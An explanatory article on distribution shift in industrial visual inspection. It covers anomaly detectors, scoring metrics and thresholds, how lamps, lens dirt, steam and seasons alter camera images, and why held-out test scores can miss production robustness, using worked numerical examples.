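# Distribution shift in industrial visual inspection and how test sets capture it

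## What an inspection system decides and how it is scored

Industrial visual inspection uses cameras and software to check manufactured parts for defects such as scratches, dents, contamination and missing components. People traditionally did this work by eye, but they tire, and many factories now use neural networks trained on example images for part of it. Those images come from one period and one set-up, while lamps, lenses, tools and customers' demands keep changing. *Distribution shift* is any difference between the images a model learned from and the images it receives in use. The harm a shift causes depends on what the system does with an image, and the way people score the system affects whether they notice the shift.

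### From the lamp to the reject bin

An inspection system might check metal brackets on a conveyor. A lamp lights each bracket from a fixed angle, a camera records an image, and a model turns the image into a number. If the number is above a set limit, a mechanism pushes the bracket into a reject bin; otherwise the bracket goes on to packing. Mascha (2023) draws this chain as product, sensor, image, model and classification, with a side branch that checks for drift. The whole chain has to run at line speed. In *Making AI production-ready*, an article about his work at the inspection company Scortex, Gutierrez gives a rate of 10 to 20 high-resolution frames per second.

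The model's only input is pixel values. A dimmer lamp and a darker casting can produce the same values, in which case no computation on that image alone can distinguish the two causes.

### Learning from defects or from good parts

A supervised classifier learns from images that people have labelled as good or defective, and labels each new image as a whole. A supervised detector also marks where the defect is. An anomaly detector learns only from defect-free images and scores how far a new image departs from them. The research literature usually calls anomaly detection "unsupervised". Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues (2025), researchers at the car-parts maker Valeo and at Intel, prefer "one-class" in their comparison of detectors, *Beyond Academic Benchmarks*, because somebody must first sort out the good parts.

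Anomaly detectors are popular because defect images are hard to get. A line that makes one bad part in a thousand must make a million parts to yield a thousand defect images, and firms are reluctant to share pictures of their failures. Someone must then outline each defect by hand, which Bergmann, Jin and colleagues (2021) call laborious in *The MVTec 3D-AD Dataset for Unsupervised 3D Anomaly Detection and Localization*. A collection of past defects is also never complete. Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Benchmarks to Reality*, their report on a competition for anomaly detectors, that hardly anyone can list every way a part may fail before production starts. Researchers often make up for the shortage by damaging good parts in a laboratory. Baitieva and colleagues note that most recent datasets made this way have only four or five types of defect, while a real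 line may have more than twenty.

Training on defect images does not guarantee a better model, though the evidence is thin, covering only two supervised models on one product. Baitieva and colleagues trained both on VAD, a production dataset with 1,000 defective training images. The models reached AUROCs of 88.6% and 89.0%, compared with 88.0% for PatchCore, an anomaly detector trained without defect images. AUROC measures how well a model's scores rank defective parts above good ones. The researchers suspect that the artificial defects some supervised models generate during training differ too much from real ones.

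Anomaly detection depends on good parts looking alike. In *Kaputt*, Hofer (2025) tested such detectors on items that vary widely in appearance and pose, and none exceeded 56.96% AUROC, compared with 50% for random guessing.

### The anomaly map and the threshold

Most anomaly detectors first produce an anomaly map, which gives a score for every pixel or patch. One of the simplest methods in the comparison by Bergmann and colleagues computes the mean and standard deviation of the training data at each position, then measures how many standard deviations a new value lies from the mean. Suppose every pixel has a standard deviation of 4. A scratch that brightens one pixel from its mean of 120 to 132 gives that pixel a score of 3. A stronger lamp that adds 12 grey levels across the image gives every pixel of a flawless part the same score. PatchCore compares features from a pretrained network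 with a stored bank of features from good parts, so raw brightness affects it less, but it also treats departure from the training images as evidence of a defect.

The system then reduces the map to one number per part. *Explainable Deep Convolutional Multi-Type Anomaly Detection* (2025) uses the mean of the map. In an image of 256 × 256 pixels, a 60-pixel scratch that scores 10 units above its surroundings raises that mean by about 0.009, slightly less than a lamp change that raises every pixel by 0.01. Using the maximum instead makes the scratch stand out, but one noisy pixel can then cause the system to reject a good part.

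The threshold is the score above which the system rejects the part. (A second threshold, applied to the map, marks individual pixels as defective.) A good part that scores above the threshold is a false reject, and a defective part that scores below it is a missed defect. False rejects are scrapped or checked again by a person, and operators stop trusting a system that produces many of them. Missed defects reach customers. Baitieva and colleagues state that in production a missed defect costs significantly more than a false reject. The ratio between the two costs differs from product to product, so choosing the right threshold requires at least a rough estimate of it.

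### Counting the errors

Suppose 1,000 brackets pass the camera and 20 of them are defective.

| | System rejects | System accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Defective (20) | 18 caught | 2 missed defects |
| Good (980) | 49 false rejects | 931 correctly passed |

Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of defective parts that the system catches (18/20, or 90%). The false-positive rate is the share of good parts that it rejects (49/980, or 5%). Precision is the share of rejected parts that are defective (18/67, or about 27%). The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here about 41%. Accuracy is 94.9%, lower than the 98% a system would score by accepting every part. At this threshold, missed defects and false rejects cost the factory the same in total if one missed defect costs as much as 24.5 false rejects.

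Precision depends heavily on the share of test images that are defective. MVTec AD, the most widely used public benchmark in the field, has 467 good and 1,258 defective test images, according to *Absolute-Unified Multi-Class Anomaly Detection via Class-Agnostic Distribution Alignment* (2024). Defective images therefore make up 73% of the test set. On this mix, the bracket system's precision would be about 98% with the same 90% recall and 5% false-positive rate.

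*Segmentation F1* applies the same calculation to pixels. Precision is the share of marked pixels that belong to a defect, and recall is the share of defect pixels that the system marks. In their competition, Heckler-Kram and colleagues pooled all pixels of a test set before computing F1, so a large stain counts for more than a hairline crack. They chose the measure to balance precision against recall. It also requires entrants to set a threshold, which researchers often don't do even though a factory has to.

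### Scores without a threshold

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold sweeps through all its values. It equals the probability that a random defective image scores higher than a random good one,

$$\text{AUROC} = P(S_{\text{defective}} > S_{\text{good}}),$$

with ties counting half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

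A detector with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the operating point a factory needs. Baitieva and colleagues fixed the share of missed defects at 2% and measured how many good parts each detector would pass. On VAD, PatchCore passed 16.5% of them, while MSFlow passed 26.6% despite its lower AUROC (84.4% against 88.0%). A factory that insisted on the 2% limit would prefer MSFlow, but with either model it would still send most of its good parts to a human inspector.

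Researchers also compute AUROC over pixels, where it flatters. Defects are tiny, so the enormous number of normal pixels keeps the false-positive rate low even when the map has conspicuous false alarms, as the survey *Deep Learning for Unsupervised Anomaly Localization in Industrial Images* (2022) explains. Large defects dominate the result too. AU-PRO, the area under the per-region overlap curve, deals with the size problem. If the ground truth contains $K$ separate defect regions $C_k$, and $P_t$ is the set of pixels above threshold $t$, then

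$$\text{PRO}(t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{|P_t \cap C_k|}{|C_k|}.$$

PRO gives every defective region equal weight. If a map covers a stain of 1,000 pixels completely and misses a scratch of 20, pixel recall is 98% and PRO is 50%. AU-PRO is the area under the curve of PRO against the pixel false-positive rate, up to a false-positive rate of $U$, divided by $U$ so that the best result is again 1. Bergmann and colleagues advise setting $U$ no higher than 0.3, because beyond that the wrongly marked pixels far outnumber the defective ones.

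Even a false-positive rate limit of 0.3 is generous, since it allows nearly 20,000 false-positive pixels on a good image of 256 × 256 pixels. Bertoldo, Ameln and colleagues (2024) show the consequence in *AUPIMO* on the pill images of MVTec AD. The best model there had 98.7% pixel AUROC and 96.7% AU-PRO, yet in the pair of anomaly maps they print, the intact pill has higher scores than the damaged one. Their measure counts recall only where the average false-positive rate on good images is between 0.001% and 0.01%, which is at most about seven pixels in a 256 × 256 image.

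Leading methods also scored so high on the older benchmarks that it was hard to tell which was better. Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues (2025) report in *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* that these methods often differed by less than one percentage point of AU-PRO. They photographed eight harder products as a replacement, on which the best methods at the time averaged below 60% AU-PRO.

### When every score rises together

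A threshold-free measure such as AUROC can hide the errors a system makes at a particular threshold. In an example with seven parts, the four good ones score 0.10, 0.16, 0.22 and 0.31, and the three defective ones score 0.28, 0.45 and 0.60. The defective part scores higher in eleven of the twelve possible pairs of one good and one defective part, so AUROC is 0.92. With the threshold at 0.35, the system makes no false rejects but misses one of the three defective parts.

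Suppose the lamp changes and every score rises by 0.15. The good parts now score 0.25, 0.31, 0.37 and 0.46, and the defective ones 0.43, 0.60 and 0.75. The order is the same, so the same eleven pairs are ranked correctly and AUROC is still 0.92. But two of the four good parts now score above the 0.35 threshold, so the system discards them. If the scores had fallen by 0.15 instead, the system would have missed two of the three defects, and AUROC would still be 0.92.

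Adding a constant $c$ to all scores doesn't change the difference between any two parts' scores, but it changes the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold $t$ to $P(S_{\text{good}} > t - c)$. AU-PRO also stays the same when all pixel scores shift by the same amount. So does any measure whose threshold is chosen on the test images, including the commonly used "F1-max", the best F1 achievable at any threshold. Segmentation F1 at a threshold chosen beforehand does reflect the shift.

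The invariance holds only within one lighting condition. Pooling the seven original scores with the seven raised ones lowers AUROC from 0.92 to 0.875, because some good parts under the new lamp score higher than defective parts under the old one. A test set that mixes conditions can therefore reveal a shift in scores that separate tests of each condition would not.

### Three forms of distribution shift

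*Shift Happens* (2021) defines dataset shift as any change in the joint distribution $P(X,Y)$, where $X$ is the image and $Y$ is the correct label. That distribution factors as $P(Y \mid X)\,P(X)$ or as $P(X \mid Y)\,P(Y)$, and the standard forms of shift differ in which factor changes.

In *covariate shift*, the distribution of images, $P(X)$, changes, but the rule linking image to label, $P(Y \mid X)$, stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. A fading lamp above the bracket line causes the same kind of shift in a factory. The definition fits less well when steam hides the scratch completely, because the same grey image may then come from a good part or a bad one, and the label can no longer be determined from the image.

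*Label shift* is a change in the defect rate $P(Y)$ with no change in how good parts or defective parts look. A worn cutting tool causes label shift if it raises the defect rate from 2% to 10% by producing more of the familiar burrs but no new kind. For the bracket system, recall, false-positive rate and AUROC do not change, but the system now misses 10 defects per thousand parts instead of 2, and precision rises from 27% to 67%. If a model outputs probabilities, Bayes' theorem can correct them for the new rate. For example, if a model trained on equal numbers of good and defective parts returns 50% for a part, the corrected probability should be 2% on a line where 2% of parts are defective.

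*Concept shift* changes $P(Y \mid X)$, the meaning of "defect". If a new customer rejects faint polishing marks that the old one accepted, the same image changes from good to defective. *A Dataset and Baseline for Deep Learning-Based Visual Quality Inspection in Remanufacturing* (2025), on used parts that a plant refurbishes, describes a related error in which surface irregularities on a slightly worn casting resembled defects from the training data but were still acceptable. Concept shift can't be corrected by transforming the images. They need new labels, and a test set with the old ones will still give the old, high score. Gutierrez describes a project team that had misunderstood the quality specification and had to annotate all its data again, which cost tens of thousands of euros and delayed the project by weeks.

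These forms occur together on real production lines. *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2026), which predicts measurements of semiconductor wafers from machine sensors, found that the sensor readings rose gradually and the target values moved from low to high over several months. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) distinguishes an anomaly, which is one unusual sample, from a shift, which is a property of many samples, so a single odd image cannot establish a shift.

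### Training, validation and held-out images

Developers divide their labelled images into training, validation and held-out sets. They fit the model's parameters on the training set and use the validation set for other choices, such as when to stop training and where to put the threshold. They should use the held-out set only for the final score. Gutierrez describes a typical first project as having about 10,000 annotated images, divided into a training and an evaluation set, and reaching perhaps 99% precision and 99% recall. He warns that most of the work remains at that point.

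Baitieva and colleagues report that developers of many published detectors stop training when the test score peaks. To measure how much the stopping point can matter, the researchers set aside 10% of VAD's training data for validation. Using that set to decide when to stop raised the AUROC of one detector, SimpleNet, from 68.4% to 82.5%, and training ended after 12 passes through the data instead of 160. When a developer uses the test images to make this decision, the reported score is higher partly because the stopping point was chosen to suit those images.

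The validation set for an anomaly detector usually contains no defects, so it can show how many good parts a threshold would reject but not how many defects the threshold would miss. The set may also be very small. MVTec 3D-AD has 22 validation scans for one of its products, which is too few to set a 1% false-reject rate because each scan is 4.5% of the set.

Developers usually split a labelled collection at random into training and test images, often keeping the proportion of each defect type the same in both sets. Two neighbouring parts on the belt, photographed in the same lighting and dust conditions, can therefore end up in different sets. The test score is then a fair estimate of performance on further images from that collection, but it does not measure performance under conditions the collection lacks.

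MVTec AD 2 includes a test set photographed under regular light and a shifted one that shows the same scenes under varied light. MVTec, the machine-vision company that publishes the dataset, keeps the correct answers for both on its own server. The validation images were all taken under regular light, so a developer has to set the threshold before seeing the lighting change, as a factory does.

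## What lighting, dirt, vapour and the seasons do to the image

The image of an unchanged part can vary as lamps fade, sunlight falls across the belt, oil settles on the lens or steam drifts past. Some of these changes make good parts look defective, and others make defects harder to find. A short formula for the value of one pixel shows which effect each change has.

### A model of one pixel

A simple model of the recorded value is

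$$I = g\,(L\,R\,t + V) + n.$$

$L$ is the light that falls on the part, and $R$ is the reflectance, the share of that light the surface sends towards the camera. The transmission $t$ is the share of the reflected light that gets through the air and the lens. $V$ is the veil, light that reaches the pixel without coming from that point on the part. The gain $g$ covers exposure time and amplification, and $n$ is noise. The camera rounds the result to a whole number, usually between 0 and 255, and cuts off anything outside that range. *Haze Visibility Enhancement* (2016), a survey of methods for clearing haze from outdoor photographs, uses similar quantities.

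A surface defect is a local change in $R$. If sound metal gives a value of 120 and a scratch reflects 25% less light, the scratch gives 90, and the contrast is 30 grey levels. A change in $L$, $t$ or $g$ multiplies that contrast, while a veil raises both values by the same amount and leaves the contrast unchanged. Noise can hide the difference between the scratch and the metal around it.

Reflectance also depends on angle. *Development of Automatic Steel Surface Inspection System toward Digital Transformation* (Konno, Shiibara and colleagues, 2024) describes how Nippon Steel points two or more cameras at the same spot on a steel strip. One camera records the mirror-like reflection of the lamp, and another records mostly scattered light. A scratch is bright in the mirror-like image and dark in the scattered one. A sliver, a thin flap of metal on the surface, is dark in the mirror-like image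 and bright in the scattered one, while dirt is dark in both. A knock that turns the lamp by a few degrees could therefore dim the image, turn a bright scratch dark, or make the scratch almost vanish.

### Lamps and daylight

Nippon Steel's older systems used fluorescent tubes and metal halide lamps, and staff had to measure their light regularly and replace them every few months. Konno and colleagues report that LEDs last several years if they are kept cool. LEDs still fade somewhat, though more slowly. If a lamp loses 20% of its output evenly, the metal falls from 120 to 96 and the scratch from 90 to 72, so the contrast between them shrinks from 30 to 24 over months, then returns abruptly when the lamp is replaced.

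An uneven change is harder to correct. Heckler-Kram and colleagues warn that ageing lamps and stray light can create brightness gradients, which may lead anomaly detectors to reject good parts. Suppose sunlight from a roof window adds 20% to the light on one side of a bracket. Sound metal there rises from 120 to 144. This 24-level change is close to the scratch's usual contrast of 30, and a system that flags any pixel more than 20 levels from its usual value would reject the good bracket. A scratch on the sunlit side would rise from 90 to 108, only 12 levels from the usual 120, so the system would miss it.

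Nippon Steel's conventional image processing has the same weakness. Konno and colleagues explain that it applies the same upper and lower brightness limits across the whole image and treats pixels at or beyond either limit as possible defects. The software first evens out the brightness (shading correction), because any remaining unevenness gives wrong results. But a correction that engineers measured in the morning does not account for afternoon sunlight.

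Too many false candidates can also cause missed defects, because every candidate takes computing time. Konno and colleagues describe how, when engineers set the limits too loosely, the queue of waiting images overflows and some of the steel passes without inspection. A bright gradient that pushed much of the strip past a well-chosen limit would presumably have the same effect.

Other work also supports the link between uneven light and false alarms, though mostly without counting them. In *Automated Visual Defect Detection for Flat Steel Surface*, a survey of about 120 publications, Luo, Fang and colleagues (2019) report that the Sobel filter, which finds edges from differences between nearby pixels, easily produces false edges on unevenly lit steel. *Defect-Intent Ambiguity Addressing for Training-Free Deterministic PCB Defect Localization* lists drifting illumination and local changes in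 reflectance among the causes of false alarms on circuit boards. That list comes from looking through examples, and some of the "false" alarms were real defects that the annotators had missed.

### Too much exposure and too little

An overexposed image permanently loses information. If the exposure is three times too long, the metal would reach 360 and the scratch 270, but the camera records both as 255, its maximum, so the scratch disappears. Darkening the image afterwards doesn't recover the scratch, because the two values stay equal.

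Underexposure makes the defect fade into noise instead. At a quarter of the proper exposure, the metal gives a level of 30 and the scratch 22.5. If the noise has a standard deviation of 4 levels, the contrast falls from 7.5 standard deviations at the proper exposure to about 1.9. In a real camera, part of the noise shrinks with the light, but more slowly than the signal does. Brightening the image in software multiplies signal and noise equally, so the ratio stays at about 1.9.

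Whether overexposure or underexposure matters more depends on the defect. *Surface Defect Detection of Bearing Rings Based on an Improved YOLOv5 Network* reports that high brightness can hide concave defects, while low brightness can hide forging waste. No single exposure suits both equally well, and drift in either direction can cause a different group of defects to be missed.

Heat adds noise even when the light is steady. A warm sensor produces a small signal, called dark current, in complete darkness. *A Billet Surface Temperature Measurement Method Based on a Water Mist Dehazing* (2025) measured dark current in an industrial camera and found that it rose roughly exponentially with the camera's temperature.

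### Dirt on the lens

Dirt on a lens blocks part of the light from the scene and scatters other light into the image, as Gu, Ramamoorthi and colleagues (2009) show in *Removing Image Artifacts Due to Dirty Camera Lenses and Thin Occluders*. In the pixel model, $t$ falls and $V$ rises.

A speck on the front of the lens rarely looks like a speck in the image, because it is far out of focus. *Forward Modeling of Dust-Induced Stray Light in Ground-Based Coronagraphs* (2026) models this for telescopes that photograph the sun's faint outer atmosphere, where light scattered by dust on the front lens spreads widely over the image. In a factory camera, a speck that covers 2% of the lens's working area dims a broad patch of the image by roughly 2%, which lowers a pixel value of 120 to about 118. Hardly any detector would react to that. A film of oil is worse because it scatters light from the whole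 scene. Even a clean camera scatters some light internally, and *Veiling Glare in High Dynamic Range Imaging* (2007) describes how this lets bright objects reduce contrast across the whole picture. With an oily lens, the glint from one polished edge can reduce the contrast of a scratch on the other side of the part.

The focus argument is weaker when the dirt is on a protective window some way in front of the lens, or when the lens has a very small aperture. In both cases, a speck casts a smaller, sharper shadow that looks more like a defect.

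The best measurements of lens dirt come from outside manufacturing. For *Characterization and Correction of the Scattering Background Produced by Dust* (2023), astronomers photographed the front lens after each measurement of the sun's corona, sliding an extra lens into the light path to bring the dust into focus as small bright spots. In *Dirty Glass* (2007), Gu, Ramamoorthi and colleagues measured the thickness and scattering of dust, dirt and fats on panes of glass in order to simulate them in computer graphics. Neither paper shows how fast a factory's lenses foul or how many extra errors result. A plant can make a cruder check by photographing a plain white card every day. Dirt on the lens stays in the same place from one image to the next, which distinguishes it from dirt on the parts.

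### Dirt on the part

Oil, dust or water on the part changes $R$ itself. The camera records the change correctly, and somebody has to decide whether the contamination counts as a defect.

Dirt often resembles a defect in shape as well as darkness. The researchers on bearing rings found oil stains that resembled some of their defect types. *LCFC-Laptop*, a dataset of laptop surfaces, contains thin, elongated dirt marks that closely resemble scratches. On hot steel, the usual sources of confusion are water drops and mill scale, the oxide layer that forms on the surface. Luo, Fang and colleagues call both pseudo-defects that trigger false detections, yet they also include water droplets in their gallery of eighteen typical defect samples. *Rain-like Layer Removal from Hot-Rolled Steel Strip* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2023) addresses splashing streaks and tiny white droplets as well as separate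 drops, and describes false alarms from such water as frequent.

An anomaly detector trained on clean parts cannot tell harmless dirt from damage, but the optical set-up can sometimes separate the two before software processes the image. Nippon Steel's two viewing angles separate dirt from scratches because dirt is dark from both angles and a scratch is not. Konno and colleagues prefer to remove harmless stains optically where possible, since stains left in the images use up computing time and contaminate the training data.

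### Steam and mist

Steam does two things at once. It blocks some of the light from the part, and it scatters light from the lamps into the camera, which produces a pale veil. The standard formula for haze is

$$I = J\,t + A\,(1-t),$$

where $J$ is the value the pixel would have without steam and $A$ is the value it would have if the steam were so thick that nothing else showed. This is the pixel model with a veil of $A(1-t)$, leaving out noise. The transmission is $t = e^{-\beta d}$, where $\beta$ measures how strongly the steam weakens light and $d$ is the length of the path through it. *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving* (2019) derives a model of this kind, with exponential weakening plus scattered light, to help check camera measurements made in bad weather.

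With $t = 0.6$ and $A = 200$, the sound metal and the scratch become

$$120 \times 0.6 + 200 \times 0.4 = 152, \qquad 90 \times 0.6 + 200 \times 0.4 = 134.$$

The image is brighter, but the contrast has fallen from 30 to 18. Steam twice as dense would square the transmission, reducing it from 0.6 to 0.36, and leave a contrast of about 11.

Software can reverse the formula by subtracting the veil of 80 and dividing by 0.6, which restores 120 and 90. But the division also multiplies the noise by 1.67. If the noise has a standard deviation of 4 levels, the scratch stands out by 7.5 standard deviations in clear air and by 4.5 in steam, both before and after the correction. The correction makes a fixed threshold usable again, but it doesn't make the scratch any easier to tell from noise. It also requires good estimates of $t$ and $A$, which both change as the steam drifts.

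### Why steam hides defects and uneven light creates them

The two worked examples can be set side by side.

| | Sound metal | Scratch | Contrast between them | Metal's distance from 120 | Scratch's distance from 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular light | 120 | 90 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 20% stray light | 144 | 108 | 36 | 24 | 12 |
| Steam, $t = 0.6$ | 152 | 134 | 18 | 32 | 14 |

A system that flags local contrast above 20 levels finds the scratch in regular light but misses it in steam. Haze tends to cause missed defects because it reduces the contrast of any defect. Stray light instead adds a pattern of its own. Where the edge of a sunbeam crosses the metal, brightness jumps by 24 levels, which is enough to cause a false reject. A very gradual change in brightness would not trigger a local test, because neighbouring pixels would hardly differ.

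By contrast, a system that compares each pixel with its usual value of 120 treats the steam itself as a defect. It rejects every part because all the sound metal is 32 levels off. The scratch is only 14 levels off, so it is the area closest to normal in the image. An even haze affects feature-based detectors such as PatchCore less, but they can still give a high score to the loss of fine texture or the edge of a drifting plume. A thin, even haze is therefore more likely to cause missed defects, and a thick or patchy one may cause false rejects as well.

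### Measurements of mist in steel plants

Of these works, the billet temperature study measures industrial mist in the most detail, though it measures temperature and not defects. In continuous casting, water sprays cool a long bar of hot steel, the billet, and fill the space around it with mist. The researchers placed a camera so that working sprays appeared only in the upper part of its view. A point on the billet took about 30 seconds to move from the mist into the clear lower part, so they could compare images of the steel with and without mist. They collected 5,200 pairs of visible and near-infrared images, half of them misty, from two grades of steel.

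Along one row of pixels, the mist caused a temperature error of 24.7 K on a surface at roughly 1,200 to 1,450 K. A neural network that estimated the transmission reduced the error to 3.9 K. The 24.7 K figure is more reliable, although any real change in the steel's temperature during those 30 seconds would count as an effect of the mist. The 3.9 K figure probably understates the error somewhat, because the network also received a typical map of the mist, which the researchers had averaged from a tenth of the test images.

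The mist darkened these images. The billet glows and the space around it is nearly dark, so there is little other light for the droplets to scatter. The researchers therefore leave the veil term out of the formula and use $I = Jt$. With $t = 0.6$, the values 120 and 90 would become 72 and 54. The contrast is again 18, but the image is darker instead of paler. Adding white haze to training images to prepare for steam would have simulated the wrong change. The mist was also denser near the nozzles and varied over time, so no single value of $t$ described a whole image.

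According to *A comprehensive benchmark analysis for sand dust image reconstruction* (2022), the haze formula also fails in sandstorms, where particles have a radius of nearly 25 micrometres, compared with 1 to 10 for fog and up to 1 for haze. The formula may not hold for coarse spray and grinding dust either. It certainly doesn't hold for condensation on the lens, because each drop bends light and distorts the image behind it.

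Other reports from steel plants mostly describe the problem rather than measure it. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising and Dehazing an Image in a Cascaded Pattern for Continuous Casting*, found that hot, evaporating fog made images both noisy and hazy, so they treated the two together. *Research on Intelligent Control Method of Camber for Medium and Heavy Plate* reports that changing light and leftover water blurred images of steel plates and interfered with edge detection. The evidence for food and washing lines is even thinner. Haque, Budnik and Yang (2022), in *CorrGAN*, say that steam from sanitizing, disinfectant fog and smoke can degrade camera images on a factory floor, but they ran their experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles.

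### Seasons

A change of season can alter every term of the pixel model. A lower sun shines further in through the windows and changes $L$. Cold air turns warm vapour into mist, which lowers $t$ and raises $V$. Summer heat increases the sensor's dark current, and a new batch of raw material may have a different reflectance.

The effect of cold has the most direct support. *ASM-VoFDehaze* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2022) studies zinc flotation, in which operators watch the froth on tanks of ground ore to judge how well the process is running. In cold surroundings, water mist and dust gather around the tanks and seriously interfere with measuring the froth. *Fast single-image dehazing based filtering and morphology* (Lei, Fei and Fei, 2024) also describes water mist forming in front of the lens in the cold and disturbing industrial measurements. Neither paper compares labelled inspection results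 from winter and summer, so they support a mechanism for seasonal errors but don't show how large those errors are.

Testing each change separately may not predict their combined effect. In the worked example, steam alone lowers the contrast to 18, and a system with a limit of 20 misses the scratch. Adding the 20% of extra sunlight raises the contrast to 21.6, so the system finds the scratch again. For a system that compares pixels with 120, the combination is worse than either change alone, because the sound metal reads about 166. Overlapping changes also make causes hard to trace. If false rejects rise in December, the sun, the cold or a new supplier could be responsible, and one year of records has no other December for comparison.

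### What optics and maintenance can remove

An enclosure around the camera and the part blocks daylight and light from neighbouring machines. The lamp inside still ages, and on a wet line the enclosure can trap steam unless air flows through it.

Where a full enclosure is impractical, a strobe can make daylight insignificant. Suppose that during a one-millisecond exposure the lamp contributes 120 grey levels and sunlight adds 24. If the lamp flashes 20 times as brightly and the exposure is 20 times shorter, the lamp still contributes 120 levels but the sun contributes only 1.2. The shorter exposure also reduces motion blur. An optical filter that passes only the lamp's colour removes most of the remaining daylight, but not the part that has the same colour.

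Steam scatters the lamp's light into the camera, which puts a veil over the image. Strobes and filters do not remove this veil because the scattered light passes through the filter and arrives during the exposure. Moving the lamp so that its beam does not cross the steam directly in front of the camera can make the veil darker, but the steam still blocks light from the part.

Moving air deals with steam and dirt more directly. Konno and colleagues describe a flow of air as Nippon Steel's basic protection against dust, and the company also encloses equipment on its hot rolling lines in water-cooled jackets. In the billet study, cooled compressed gas kept the camera clean and at about 25 °C, but the experiment was short. An air knife, which blows a thin, fast sheet of air, can push loose water off a part before the part reaches the camera. It won't remove mill scale or a dried oil stain, and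 a partly blocked nozzle may leave a streak of water that looks like a defect.

Cleaning the lens restores transmission and removes the haze caused by dirt, but dirt builds up again until the next cleaning. Each cleaning also changes the image suddenly. If engineers set the threshold while the lens was dirty, the same harmless mark will have more contrast after cleaning, and the system may start to reject good parts.

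## Why a held-out score can miss robustness: the theory

A line may run in steam for a few hours a week in summer and most mornings in winter. The model's error rate over a season is an average of its error rates under each condition, weighted by how often each occurs, so it can rise while the model, the parts and the defects stay the same. Developers can also make a model much more accurate in steam without raising its held-out score, because the held-out images contain hardly any steam.

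### Error as a weighted average

Sort all images into conditions $c$, such as clear air and steam, so that each image belongs to exactly one. If $w(c)$ is the share of images in condition $c$ and $R(c)$ is the model's error rate on them, the overall error rate is

$$R = \sum_c w(c)\,R(c), \qquad \sum_c w(c) = 1.$$

A held-out set has the weights of the weeks in which somebody collected the images. Production has its own weights, which change with the season and the state of the equipment, and the error they give is the *production-weighted error*. If the model's error rate within each condition is the same in both places, then

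$$R_{\text{prod}} - R_{\text{held}} = \sum_c \left[w_{\text{prod}}(c) - w_{\text{held}}(c)\right] R(c).$$

Augmentation that lowers $R(c)$ in one condition $c$ lowers the held-out error by that reduction times $w_{\text{held}}(c)$. If the weight is zero, the improvement has no effect on the held-out score.

The assumption of equal error within a condition fails if January's steam is thicker than October's. Splitting steam into thin and thick fixes this but requires collecting and labeling more images. The formula works for any measure that is an average over images, including the missed-defect rate (with weights that count only defective parts) and the cost per part. It doesn't work for AUROC, which compares pairs of images that may come from different conditions.

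Research on everyday photographs gives the formula some support. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) groups test images by how easily a model confuses them with other classes. Shifted test sets contained more of the confusing images, and the paper identifies this change as a major cause of the drop in accuracy. But the groups are based on model outputs, so they probably track errors more closely than groups based on steam or lamp age would.

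### Two models and a winter of steam

Suppose a factory is choosing between two models. Model P errs on 1.0% of clear images and 20% of steamy ones. Model Q, whose developers added artificial steam to its training images, errs on 1.2% of clear images and 6% of steamy ones. In the held-out set, 1% of the images are steamy. In winter, steam is present during 15% of production.

| | Clear | Steam | Held-out set (1% steam) | Winter production (15% steam) |
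|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.0% | 20% | 1.19% | 3.85% |
| Q | 1.2% | 6% | 1.25% | 1.92% |

P's held-out error is $0.99 \times 1.0 + 0.01 \times 20 = 1.19\%$, and its winter error is $0.85 \times 1.0 + 0.15 \times 20 = 3.85\%$. A developer who chooses by held-out score picks P, which makes 1,930 more errors than Q on 100,000 winter parts.

Augmentation lowered Q's score by 0.2 points on clear images and raised it by 14 points on steamy ones. In the held-out set, where 1% of images are steamy, the gain adds only 0.14 points to the overall score, while the loss subtracts 0.198. In winter, when 15% are steamy, the gain adds 2.1 points and the loss subtracts 0.17. The two models score equally when the share of steamy images, $w$, satisfies $0.2\,(1-w) = 14\,w$, which gives a share of about 1.4%. Q would have had the better held-out score if the collection period had included a few more damp mornings.

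Chance affects this comparison even more than the weather does. The standard error of an error rate measured on $n$ images is $\sqrt{R(1-R)/n}$, which for P on 1,000 images is about 0.34 points. The models differ by only 0.06 points, or less than one image in 1,000, so the test cannot show which is better on this mix. Testing both on the same images removes some noise, but no method can reliably detect a difference of less than one image. A much larger held-out set would make the choice worse, because with separate sets of nearly 290,000 images for each model, the difference would reach two standard errors and the factory would confidently choose P.

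About 200 steamy images would distinguish P from Q with less testing. The expected number of failures is 40 for P and 12 for Q, a gap of more than four standard errors. But that test alone exaggerates Q's overall advantage, which is 14 points in steam and 1.93 over winter production. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual definition of robustness to image corruption as average performance over a set of corruptions. This definition has a similar limitation, because benchmarks usually give each corruption the same weight, however rare it is in a particular factory.

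### Near-duplicates on both sides of the split

When a random split divides neighbouring parts, or two images of the same part, between the training and test sets, a model can classify the test image by its resemblance to a training image whose label it has memorised. This helps little on parts it has never seen.

*Scoring, Not Learning* (2026), a study of retail product recognition, found that shuffling a collection of shop photographs left 60.5% of test images with a pixel-identical twin in the training set. The model classified 43.8% of those images correctly and 28.7% of the rest. These figures imply an overall score of about 38%, roughly nine points above the score on images without a twin. Some of the gap may have another cause, since shops may reuse the clearest photographs most often.

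In other collections, duplicates barely matter. In *E-Waste-Bench*, Lobandi, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) examined photographs of used data-centre hardware. A random split would leave 75% of the test images with a near-duplicate in the training set. Near-duplicates raised accuracy by 3.0 points when a model had labelled the test images, but by less than 0.1 points when people had. The difference is probably because the labelling model makes the same mistake on both copies, so a classifier that memorises the mistake is marked correct for repeating it. A factory that labels its images with its old inspection software could have the same problem.

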